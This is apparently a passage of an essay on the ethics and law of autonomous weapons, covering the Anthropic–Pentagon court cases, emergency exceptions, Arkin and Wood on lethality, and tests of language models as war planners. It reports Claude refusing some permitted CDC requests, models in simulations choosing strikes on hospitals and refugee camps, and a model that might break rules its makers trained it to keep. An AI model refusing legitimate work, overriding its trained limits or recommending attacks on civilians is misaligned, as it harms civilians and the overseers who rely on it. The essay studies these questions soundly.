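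The government won in Washington on 25 September, when Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A third judge dissented. The law in this case applies to "any person" and covers the risk that someone will manipulate how a product works, whereas the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but he held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that the company trained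 the model and could in theory supply updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

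Neither court had to decide whether an AI system may make lethal decisions, or whether an exception for missile defence would have been enough. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier, and argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract by ordinary means.

### A list or a general permission?

Michael has a good point about listing emergencies in advance. Any list written today will miss some, and an enemy who learns what is on it can plan an attack that isn't. An officer who is unsure whether a case is covered may hesitate, and negotiating a new exception may take months.

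He can also ask why a company should control the list. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Nobody elected Anthropic, and its limits could change with its management. Under "all lawful uses", the law of war and the Pentagon's own directive and testing would still restrict what the military could do.

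The main objection to a general permission is that it covers far more than the cases used to argue for it. Michael's examples were hypersonic missiles and a swarm of drones descending on a base where soldiers are asleep, and neither involves a lethal decision. "All lawful uses" would also include a drone that hunts infantry, if it could comply with the law of war. It would also include whatever becomes lawful later, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

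The missile question also assumes that Claude works. Anthropic's stated reason for the ban was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that its mistakes might kill American troops or civilians. In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue made a similar complaint about the imaginary ticking bombs that people use to defend torture, and suggested that "artificial cases make bad ethics". We are told that the method will work and that nothing else will, when in practice these are the things people would have to find out. (The Pentagon can reply that it tests each model itself before using it, and need not take the manufacturer's word on what the model can do.)

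An exception can describe a kind of threat instead of a scenario, so Michael's point about lists is weaker than it looks. A contract could permit automatic fire at any object that has nobody on board and is about to hit people or whatever the weapon is defending. This would cover the hypersonic missile, the drone swarm and many weapons that don't exist yet. Anthropic's phrase "missile defense and similar uses" is close to such an exception, and a US bill on autonomous weapons also exempts missile defence.

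Some emergencies would still fall outside the clause. A piloted aircraft might dive at a ship, or attackers on foot might overrun a base faster than the guards could react. A general permission would cover these cases, so we need to compare the drawbacks of each policy.

Suppose that over twenty years the narrow permission fails in *m* emergencies, each of which costs *L* lives. The general permission avoids those losses, but the army also uses it for *N* ordinary attacks on people. Let *x* be the number of additional people whom the machine wrongly kills in each of those attacks, compared with a human choosing the targets. The narrow permission costs fewer lives if

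*N* × *x* > *m* × *L*.

If one emergency is missed, 200 people die in it, and there are 10,000 ordinary attacks, the narrow permission is better when *x* is above 0.02, or one additional wrongful death in every fifty attacks. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the number of ordinary attacks matters a great deal, and people who discuss only the missile leave it out.

Some advocates think that *x* is negative, because machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. If they are right, the general permission saves lives even if no emergency happens, and the missile adds little to the case for it. The argument from emergencies is needed mainly when machines do worse than people in ordinary attacks, and in that case a general permission leads to more deaths in each of those attacks.

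### An excuse is not an authority

In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court considered the same step from an extreme case to a general permission. Interrogators of the General Security Service had violently shaken Palestinian suspects, deprived them of sleep and tied them in painful positions. A government commission had concluded in 1987 that the necessity defence allowed "moderate" physical pressure, and the service then wrote guidelines for using it. The state's main example was a suspect who knows where a bomb is and will reveal it in time only if somebody hurts him.

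The judges, led by Aharon Barak, accepted that an interrogator who used force in such a case might be able to plead necessity at a criminal trial. But they held that this gave nobody the authority to use force, or to write rules for using it. They reasoned that the necessity defence concerns one person's improvised reaction to an unforeseen event, so it can't be the source of a general power. If the state wanted that power, parliament would have to try to create it by statute.

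Under the ruling, an interrogator has to be sure enough about the bomb to risk prosecution, which should discourage him from treating every suspect as the extreme case. But this works only if prosecution is a real possibility. The attorney general soon published guidance on when he might not prosecute, and in the Tbeish case (2018) the same court refused to order a criminal investigation of interrogators whom a suspect had accused of torture. An excuse that everyone knows beforehand will succeed is hard to distinguish from permission.

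After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany's parliament worried that somebody might fly a hijacked airliner into a building or a stadium, so it passed section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act. The section, in force from 2005, let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down in February 2006. It held that the constitution's rules on disasters did not allow the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers violated their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others. The judges said human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last, rejecting the argument by the government's supporters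 that the passengers would soon die anyway. They added that officials would often have to decide within minutes, without reliable information about what was happening on board.

The judges did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an aircraft with nobody on board, or one carrying only the attackers. That is close to the distinction between Michael's missiles and the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude, though not the same, since the attackers are people too. The ruling did not cover war, and the judges expressly left open how criminal law would treat someone who shot down an airliner anyway.

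In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would give the order regardless, relying on an emergency beyond the law. The head of an association of fighter crews advised pilots not to obey such an order. The court's ruling left both Jung and the pilots with a choice, and each could expect to be held accountable for it afterwards.

### When the country itself might fall

The German judges also left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the legal and political order itself. The American philosopher Michael Walzer had discussed such a case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), using Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency". Walzer thinks that an army may deliberately attack civilians only if defeat is imminent and would be a catastrophe far worse than an ordinary lost war. His example is Britain after the fall of France. A Nazi victory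 seemed close, and bombers were the only weapon Britain could use to attack Germany directly, but they were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city.

Critics have attacked this from both sides. The Australian philosopher Tony Coady asks why a state should have an exemption that smaller groups facing destruction would lack. He also fears that leaders will declare supreme emergencies too easily, and would rather allow no exceptions to the ban on attacking civilians. Consequentialists ask why saving enough lives can outweigh the ban when a country might fall, but not in lesser emergencies. Part of Walzer's answer to both is that the rule still applies during the emergency, so leaders who break it do wrong even if they had to, and should bear the guilt.

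That answer seems unsatisfying as philosophy, since it is strange to blame people for doing what they ought to do. It is more convincing as advice about institutions, because leaders who expect blame have a reason to look hard for alternatives.

If a government permits something for an emergency, the permission should have an end date, and somebody should have to argue for renewing it. Otherwise the practice can continue after the emergency ends. By Walzer's account, Britain's emergency ended well before its bombing of Germany reached its height, and most of the German civilians who died in the raids died after the emergency had ended. By then Britain had built the bombers and trained the crews, and it kept using them. Reviewing the permission every year would also help Michael, because nobody would have to foresee twenty years of emergencies.

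### What software can't do

The Israeli and German courts kept the rule strict and relied on a person to decide whether to break it. Neither the courts nor Walzer, writing in 1977, considered autonomous weapons, so applying their reasoning to machines is an inference, and it raises a difficulty.

An interrogator can break the rule and then face a judge. An autonomous weapon follows the conditions its designers gave it, so it will attack people in an emergency only if they included an exception for that. Such an exception is a general rule written in advance, and the weapon will apply it whenever its sensors indicate that the conditions hold. Designers can't leave the weapon to break the rule when necessary and answer for it afterwards, because a weapon can't be held accountable. They have to permit in advance whatever a court might otherwise have excused later.

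An exception in software also takes effect in every copy. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons with this exception, and each checks once a day for an emergency that would let it attack people. Over twenty years they make 1,000 × 365 × 20, or 7.3 million, checks. If one check in a million wrongly detects an emergency, there will be about seven false alarms. If there is one real emergency in that time, most uses of the exception will be mistakes. Soldiers have false alarms too, but a soldier who expects to stand trial has a reason to check again before attacking.

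One reply is that soldiers also act on standing orders written long before a battle, so the difference between them and machines is partly one of degree. Another is that modern AI models do not simply follow a list of conditions. A model like Claude might weigh the circumstances and decide to break a rule its makers had trained it to keep. But a weapon that decides for itself when its rules no longer apply is not reassuring, and nobody could put it on trial.

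A better reply is to leave the exception out of the weapon's standing instructions and let a person add it when needed. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed robots with built-in restrictions that an operator could override if the operator took responsibility for doing so. An officer who lifts a restriction on attacking people is in much the same position as the Israeli interrogator. Ninety seconds may be enough time to lift it if somebody is on duty and has a working link to the weapon, but not if everyone is asleep or the enemy is jamming the link. In those cases the weapon needs permission in advance, which the clause about objects with nobody on board would provide for missiles and drones.

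The difference between rules for people and rules in software also matters in the dispute with Anthropic. Its usage policy was a contract, and Judge Lin found that the company could not technically enforce it or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. An officer who needed Claude to stop a missile could have breached the contract and dealt with the legal dispute afterwards. A refusal trained into the model is harder to get round. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but nobody could make such a fix in 90 seconds. Michael's worry therefore applies much more strongly to trained refusals.

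Breaking a contract at the last moment would also work only if the system were ready. Engineers would have to connect Claude to radars and interceptors and test the result, which could take years, during which nobody could claim that a missile was on its way. So Michael was right that missile defence needs permission in advance, which, by his own account, Anthropic had offered.

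## Would machines kill fewer people unnecessarily?

Some advocates of a general permission believe that machines would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do. Most who make this claim are thinking of civilians, whom soldiers kill by mistake or in anger. But an enemy soldier's death can also be unnecessary, if wounding or capturing him would have served the same purpose. In *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that the better the machines become, the harder it is to justify letting them kill anyone.

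### Fear and anger

The best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed robots with built-in restrictions that an operator could lift. He points out that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a young man holding what may be a rifle risks his life by waiting, and risks it more by walking over to look. A robot can walk over, and if the young man shoots it, the army loses only a machine. A robot also wouldn't kill to avenge dead friends. Arkin expects robots to kill some innocent people too, but fewer than soldiers do, and only by mistake.

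Wood strengthens this case before he attacks it. Sensors can measure the range, the wind and the target's movement, so a robot should aim better than any marksman. It can also take in new information faster, and it should be less prone to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. (He adds that a robot may pick up other biases from its training.)

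The evidence about anger comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq. Wood gives these figures:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Admitted harming non-combatants when it was not necessary | 4% | 7% |

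About a tenth of both groups admitted to damaging or destroying property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, and unnecessary violence against non-combatants was seven times more likely when the soldier was angry. The risk of unethical behaviour was also 1.5 to 2 times higher among those who had lost a member of their unit, or who showed signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress.

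These figures are troubling, and the true ones may be worse, since people tend to hide such things. But they measure attitudes and admissions, and "harming" someone can include kicking them as well as killing them. They don't show how many civilians died because a soldier was angry and how many because he mistook them for fighters. Anger may also explain less than the comparison suggests, because troops who see the heaviest fighting may be both angrier and more often in situations where they can hurt civilians.

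On 29 August 2021 the crew of a remotely piloted American drone followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and then fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Self-preservation had little to do with the mistake, since nobody in the crew was in danger. The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things. Arkin's supporters could say that a machine might have avoided the bias. But the drone already had the first of Arkin's advantages, because it had nobody on board to protect. Unmanned weapons in general have that advantage, and an army can have it without letting software choose the target.

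Emotions can also save lives, as when a soldier feels pity and holds his fire. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson, an official at the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robots in 2005, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." But never forgetting orders is a drawback if a robot is ordered to shoot everyone in a village.

The same entry suggests that machines may be more transparent than soldiers, because up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had hurt an innocent person. These figures come from subtracting the table's 55 and 40 per cent from 100, so they may include people who were undecided. A robot can record what it did, but people outside the army may never see the record, and in September states removed traceability from the Geneva text.

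Arkin is more cautious than many who cite him. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards, though he didn't want a permanent ban.

### Safer than what?

Governments also make the humanitarian argument. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), an American working paper of 4 November 2026 argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. It said that state practice shows that appropriate use of autonomous functions can help armies follow the law and "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". It concluded that hampering such responsible innovation would defeat the convention's own humanitarian purpose.

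The claim about risk is modest and almost certainly true. A landmine that switches itself off after a month is safer for farmers than one that stays live for decades. Some artillery shells release small charges that search for an armoured vehicle and destroy themselves if they don't find one. A gunner who fires two of these instead of a hundred ordinary shells will probably kill fewer people in the houses nearby. The United States has used such reasoning for years. Its 2018 working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* also drew on existing state practice.

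But the American comparison is with weapons that lack autonomous functions, and an army today has better options than those. Suppose that shelling a village to destroy one launcher kills ten civilians on average, a drone that searches for the launcher by itself kills three, and a drone whose pilot locks on to the launcher kills two. (These numbers are invented.) The American statement would then be true, but it would give no reason to prefer the autonomous drone to the piloted one. The advocates need to show that civilians are safer when software chooses the target than when a person chooses it with the same camera and guidance.

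T. X. Hammes, an American military scholar, goes further in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023). He notes that the United States has had autonomous weapons since at least 1979, when it fielded a sea mine that launched a torpedo at targets its sensors recognised. He thinks it fair to assume that smart mines, which try to tell combatants from non-combatants, hurt fewer innocent people than mines that explode under anyone. The assumption is reasonable, but his main example is again a sea mine, and telling a warship from a trawler is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

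Despite his title, Hammes also concedes that it was right to refuse autonomous weapons in America's long campaign of drone strikes against individuals, when analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and that it would still be right under those conditions. His argument is about a major war with thousands of drones in the air, in which a country that fights without autonomous weapons may lose many people and perhaps the war. This is the strategic argument again, and it could justify the weapons even if they killed more civilians in each attack than people would.

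Opponents of autonomous weapons expect machines to kill more people unnecessarily. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias among the dangers. Casualty figures from comparable attacks by machines and by people could settle the question, but no government seems to have published any.

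### If they aim so well, why kill?

Wood grants, for the sake of argument, that robots aim better than soldiers, think faster, stay calm and can take more risks. He argues that an army wins by causing casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive. A robot that shoots an enemy in the knee has therefore caused a casualty. If killing him would add nothing, Wood argues, it is wrong to kill him, so designers should make the robot aim at the limbs or the lower torso. Wood thinks the case for not killing is even stronger when the enemy are insurgents, because some of the people the robot shoots will turn out to be civilians, and because a state that treats insurgents as criminals ought to arrest and try them.

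Wood accepts that killing may sometimes be necessary, but says a robot can then ask a human for permission. Anyone who wants a robot to kill without permission therefore has to show both that killing is sometimes necessary and that no human could or should make the decision.

Wood's legal argument relies on the rules for weapons, which are stricter in one respect than the rules for soldiers. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration condemned arms that make death inevitable. A soldier may aim at an enemy's chest, but Wood says that a robot is a weapon, so where it aims is part of its design, and that a design that kills when wounding would be enough is unlawful.

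This goes further than the law as it is usually read. Rifles and shells kill many of the people they hit, but they are lawful because the injuries serve a military purpose. The rule prohibits things like fragments that X-rays can't detect, which make a wound worse without making the weapon more useful. A robot that fires an ordinary bullet into a man's chest injures him just as a soldier's shot would. Wood also cites a proposal the ICRC published in 1997, under which a weapon would fail if more than 25 per cent of its victims died in the field or more than 5 per cent in hospital. States objected, and the ICRC later withdrew the proposal.

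The ban on blinding lasers is also awkward for Wood. These lasers disable soldiers without killing them, which is what Wood wants from a weapon, but states banned them as too cruel.

The moral argument is better. It resembles Lazar's condition, which forbids a killing if a gentler option is nearly as good. It is strongest when only the robot is at risk, because it is hard to justify killing the man if nobody's life depends on stopping him at once.

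#### The concession

Wood admits that if lethal robots are more effective than non-lethal ones, necessity is no objection to using them. He has "no direct response" to someone who thinks they are more effective. He instead cites article 36 of the same protocol, which requires states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful. He thinks a state must therefore show that lethality brings an advantage large enough to justify the added deaths.

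A small difference in effectiveness would be enough to trigger this concession. Suppose a robot stops 95 of every 100 fighters when it aims at the chest, but only 85 when it aims at the legs, which are narrower and move more. Aiming at the legs leaves ten more fighters in the battle, and any commander would call stopping them a military advantage. The robot could fire again after a miss, which might close the gap against one enemy but probably not against twenty. Under Lazar's condition, we would still have to ask whether stopping those ten fighters was worth the additional deaths. The law of war hardly requires this weighing for enemy fighters, so Wood's legal argument depends on the two designs being almost equally effective.

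Article 36 doesn't help him much either. It requires a state to reach a conclusion, but not to convince anyone else. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, though it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

#### Shooting to wound

A shot to the leg or lower torso can kill. If the bullet cuts the femoral artery, a man can bleed to death within minutes, and the lower torso contains the bowel and several large blood vessels. Wood acknowledges that some of the wounded would die, particularly where medical help is slow. In Ukraine it is often very slow, because drones attack the people who come to collect the wounded. A man with a shattered knee can also still fire a rifle, which endangers the infantry behind the robot even if losing the robot is acceptable.

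A robot that aimed at the legs instead of the chest would probably save many lives. Suppose 70 per cent of people shot in the chest die, and 20 per cent of those shot in the legs. Aiming at the legs would then prevent 50 deaths for every 100 people hit. But an army may use a weapon more freely if it thinks of it as non-lethal, and fire at people it isn't sure about. If the robot shot 350 people in the legs instead of 100 in the chest, 70 would die in either case, but the other 280 would be wounded, many of them for life.

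#### Drones that explode

Most small drones don't shoot at all. The Kargu-2 and the Molniya carry explosive charges, and there is no way to aim an explosion at somebody's knee. Wood foresaw this problem, although the weapon he had in mind was the Hellfire missile. He noted that a Hellfire cost about $117,000 and a bullet only cents, so small drones armed with guns might be the better weapon as well as the less deadly one. The war in Ukraine has gone the other way. A small explosive drone can cost a few hundred dollars, and recoil makes it difficult to shoot accurately from something so light. (Ground robots with machine guns suit Wood's argument better, and Ukraine has used some under remote control.)

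Wood also suggests that a drone could request permission to kill as soon as it detects the enemy. To save time in a fast fight, a human could give it blanket permission to use whatever force it judges appropriate. But then software would again be choosing whom to kill, which is a lethal decision in the sense used here, and the advantage of having a human in the loop would be lost. If the permission covers only one target, Wood is describing a drone whose operator approves each attack.

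When nobody answers in time, Wood's robot continues with non-lethal force. An explosive drone can't do that, so it would have to abort, and a jammer could again stop the attack. Wood accepts that civilians or friendly troops may sometimes die because a robot had to hold back. He believes fewer people would die on average, but gives no figures.

Explosives allow more restraint when the target is an object. A drone can hit a tank's tracks, or a launcher whose crew has walked away. Wood quotes John Canning, an American engineer whose "dream machine" would take an enemy soldier's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. No army has such a machine, but a drone that destroys an empty launcher similarly removes a weapon without killing its crew. It would also fit the ICRC's proposal to let autonomous weapons attack military objects but not people.

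### What would the machine have to judge?

Wood's robot has to recognise when killing is necessary in order to ask at the right time. He doubts that a machine can do even this reliably, because which way of stopping someone does the least harm is partly a moral question. This doesn't contradict his earlier concession that robots see and aim well, because he didn't grant that they have good moral judgment.

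Proportionality is harder still to judge. If one of the rocket launchers is parked beside a farmhouse where a family of five lives, someone deciding whether to attack must estimate how many of the family would die and what the army would gain. The gain depends on how many rockets are left, whether the crew will fire again soon and whether the enemy has a spare launcher. A computer may well estimate these things better than an officer. But the law then requires weighing the deaths against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Destroying the same launcher may also be worth much more just before an offensive than a week later.

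Designers could impose a unit. Let officers give each target a score *A* for military advantage, let *E* be the number of civilian deaths the software expects, and let the weapon attack only if

*E* ≤ *k* × *A*.

If the launcher has a score of 40 and *k* is 0.05, the weapon may attack when the expected number of civilian deaths is two or fewer. The multiplication is simple, and all the difficulty is in choosing the 40 and the 0.05, which people did, perhaps months earlier and for a different war. In that sense, the machine applies a person's earlier judgment of proportionality to a family that person knew nothing about, rather than making its own.

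Human commanders use crude numbers too. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They reportedly proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved every one, so a fair comparison would be between machines and real commanders, not an imaginary human who agonises over each case.

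Intent is difficult to judge for a different reason. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and the two look the same on camera. Somebody who knows the district might know that farmers there open the irrigation channels after dark, or notice that the man waves to a passing neighbour. A simple target profile can't use such facts, but an AI model that combines video with extensive background knowledge might use some of them. People are not reliable at judging intent either. In Kabul, analysts seem to have mistaken containers of water for explosives.

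An attacker must also recognise enemies whom the law protects because they are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Under article 41 of Additional Protocol I, they lose that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Haines worries that autonomous weapons can't understand contextual signals the way a human does.

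A case from May 2023 shows how irregular surrender signals can be. Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, was alone in a trench near Bakhmut when Ukrainian drones attacked him. He had no white flag, and there was no agreed way to surrender to a drone. He pleaded by gesturing at the drones. The Ukrainians watching the video worked out what he wanted and dropped a note telling him to follow a drone, and he walked across the battlefield into captivity.

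Designers could train software on many scenes of people surrendering. But once enemy soldiers discover that a drone spares anybody with raised hands, some will raise them until it has flown past. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but people have done it. A patrol can take such a soldier prisoner, while an explosive drone with ten minutes of battery left can only attack him or leave him.

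The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) states that no rule requires a machine to make these judgements itself, such as whether its target is a military objective. People can make the assessment beforehand and then confine the weapon, perhaps to a certain area. This works well for a radar in an empty desert but badly for surrender, since a commander who approves an area in the morning can't know who in it will surrender in the afternoon.

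### Tests of language models

Language models can at least discuss these questions, and armed forces have begun trying them out as planning aids. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three models in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five actions were attacks on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five, which may or may not be lawful, were attacks on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten for each of three regions.

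| Model | Civilian targets attacked per simulation | Simulations with at least one such attack | Dual-use targets attacked per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one sixth | 14.77 |

The averages are rough because there were so few simulations. For attacks on civilian targets, only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. No gap was significant for dual-use targets. The choice of region made little difference to attacks on civilian targets.

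The models in the table clearly avoided civilian targets. Each simulation involved 252 choices (three actions for each of six countries on each of 14 turns), and a program that picked at random would attack civilian targets 42 times on average. But 0.90 attacks per simulation is still a bad result, because a human staff officer who proposed bombing even one refugee camp would presumably lose their job.

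The models' attacks on civilian and dual-use targets also became deadlier as the war went on. Drinkall gave each type of target an estimated death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for attacks on the two categories combined rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This is worrying in a planning aid, since a commander would probably rely on it most well into a crisis.

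Drinkall acknowledges that half of the options given to the models were strikes, which may have encouraged them to attack, and that the simulation left out random events and uncertain information. The estimated death tolls are useful only for comparing models. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they might do better.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested knowledge of the rules instead. With help from language models, they wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation, and people then checked them. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. About twenty models scored from 81.1 per cent (Mistral 7B, a small model) to 95.4 per cent (Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o). Even the best two got roughly 24 questions wrong. A few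 models sometimes refused to answer, but never more than 1.7 per cent of the time.

One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is what the commander needs to know. This is hard to avoid in a test where every question must have an answer that follows unambiguously from the text. Other questions have nothing to do with killing, such as one about processing a general's financial disclosure form.

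Even so, Johns and colleagues found that models were worse at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty than at picking out facts. They conclude that using general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls would be premature, and that a high score is not evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

GPT-4o answered about 95 per cent of the questions on the rules correctly, and it attacked a civilian target in about a third of the simulations. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but evidently a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it when playing a country at war. Other researchers have given models plainly unlawful orders and counted how often they refused. Drinkall thinks this is useful but insufficient, since much of the risk in a real conflict comes from orders that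 aren't plainly unlawful.

We can't learn much from any of this about a weapon like the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which recognised a propane tank without a language model. A test of such a weapon would have to include smoke, bad light, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to fool it.

Whether a machine would kill fewer people unnecessarily depends partly on where the army uses it. Suppose a drone's software correctly identifies 99 per cent of fighters and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of civilians as fighters. On a street with one fighter and 200 civilians, it would pick out the fighter and two civilians on average, so about two thirds of its victims would be civilians. In a trench with 50 fighters and one civilian, only about one victim in 5,000 would be a civilian, though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy in both places.

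### The soldiers nobody tested

Neither study put soldiers through the same test, and Drinkall acknowledges that his has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. This is a serious gap, because the humanitarian argument depends on comparing machines with soldiers. A machine that attacks a civilian in one case out of fifty is far worse than trained soldiers if they do so in one out of five hundred, but far better if they do so in one out of ten.

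A fair trial would be possible. Armies already train with simulators, blank ammunition and actors who play civilians. An independent team could give the same scenes to soldiers on the spot, to remote pilots, to pilots with recognition software and to software alone. The scenes should include people who surrender, people who pretend to, wounded fighters and farmers with spades. The team would count how many civilians each group shot, how many fighters it shot but could have captured, and how many real attackers it missed. The last count is essential because a machine that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score.

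Software acting alone would have to kill fewer people unnecessarily than pilots assisted by software, not just fewer than the frightened soldier in Arkin's example. If it did worse than the pilots, it could still be justified where jamming or numbers made it impossible to use them, but on operational rather than humanitarian grounds. A trial would also probably make soldiers look better than they are in war, as Arkin could rightly object, because an actor can't really make a soldier fear for his life or grieve for a friend.

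Even a weapon that did better in such a trial might not reduce the number of people killed. If autonomous drones killed 30 per cent fewer civilians in each attack, but were so cheap and so safe for the army that it made 50 per cent more attacks, the total number of civilians killed would rise by 5 per cent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). An advocate can reply that the additional attacks might end the war sooner, but armies have often expected new weapons to shorten wars and been disappointed.

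## Is it wrong for a machine to decide, even when the killing is necessary?

Suppose software easily beats pilots in a fair trial, and an army lets it kill only when killing is necessary in Lazar's sense, meaning that no less harmful option would protect the people under threat nearly as well. A drone searching a forest road finds three soldiers loading a launcher that is about to fire on a town. Jamming has cut the drone off from its operator, and there are no civilians nearby. The drone kills all three. Hardly anyone would object if a pilot had chosen the same targets, so anyone who objects to the drone's attack has to explain why it matters that software chose them.

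### Killed by something that doesn't know what a life is

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, finds it "morally repugnant" for machines to choose targets and take lives without human control (Al-Monitor, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objected in a statement on 13 November 2026 that machines "cannot understand the value of human life" (quoted in Common Dreams). In *The machines must not choose who dies*, the Jesuit writer Owuamanam (2026) similarly holds that a decision to end a life "requires a conscience".

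Philosophers and lawyers usually develop this thought as an argument about human dignity. One version goes like this:

1. Killing someone is permissible only if a person has considered that individual's life and judged that there is enough reason to end it.
2. Software can't do this, because it has no idea what a life is.
3. The officer who activated the weapon couldn't do it either, without knowing whom the weapon would find.
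4. So the drone wronged the three soldiers, even though a pilot could rightly have killed them.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, came close to the first premise when he wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, defended a similar principle in 2012 by comparing killing in war with a trial. He thought software should not replace judges, however well it performed, because a system of justice consists of people judging people. He concluded that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). If software became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would use it to advise them.

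The obvious reply is that a shell doesn't know what a life is either. The law professor Heller's 2023 paper, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives many examples of attacks in which nobody considers each life. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, goes after any submarine within its range once a helicopter crew has dropped it near a sonar contact. Infantry sometimes fire into an area because the enemy is probably somewhere in it, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. The first premise would therefore condemn much ordinary warfare. A pacifist can accept that, but most opponents of autonomous weapons don't want to.

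They could narrow the premise to weapons that classify people, as the drone did when it examined three men and sorted them into a category of things to attack. A shell doesn't do this. Heyns wrote that the victim of such a weapon "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed". This captures what many people find chilling about these weapons. But the narrower premise wouldn't apply if the army had shelled the whole clearing without looking, which would have killed a medic who happened to be there along with the others. It is hard to believe that shelling shows more respect for the people in the clearing than using a drone that would have spared the medic.

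Asaro's comparison with a trial fits the civilian in the restaurant, who telephones targeting information to an air force, much better than it fits the three soldiers. A court punishes people for what they have done, after hearing them. Soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers because of which side they are on, without a hearing, whether a pilot or a program selects the target. The civilian has lost his protection only if his own actions contribute directly enough to harming one side for the other's benefit, and somebody has to interpret his conduct to establish that. Killing him is closer to passing sentence, so the case for having a person decide is much stronger than it is for the soldiers.

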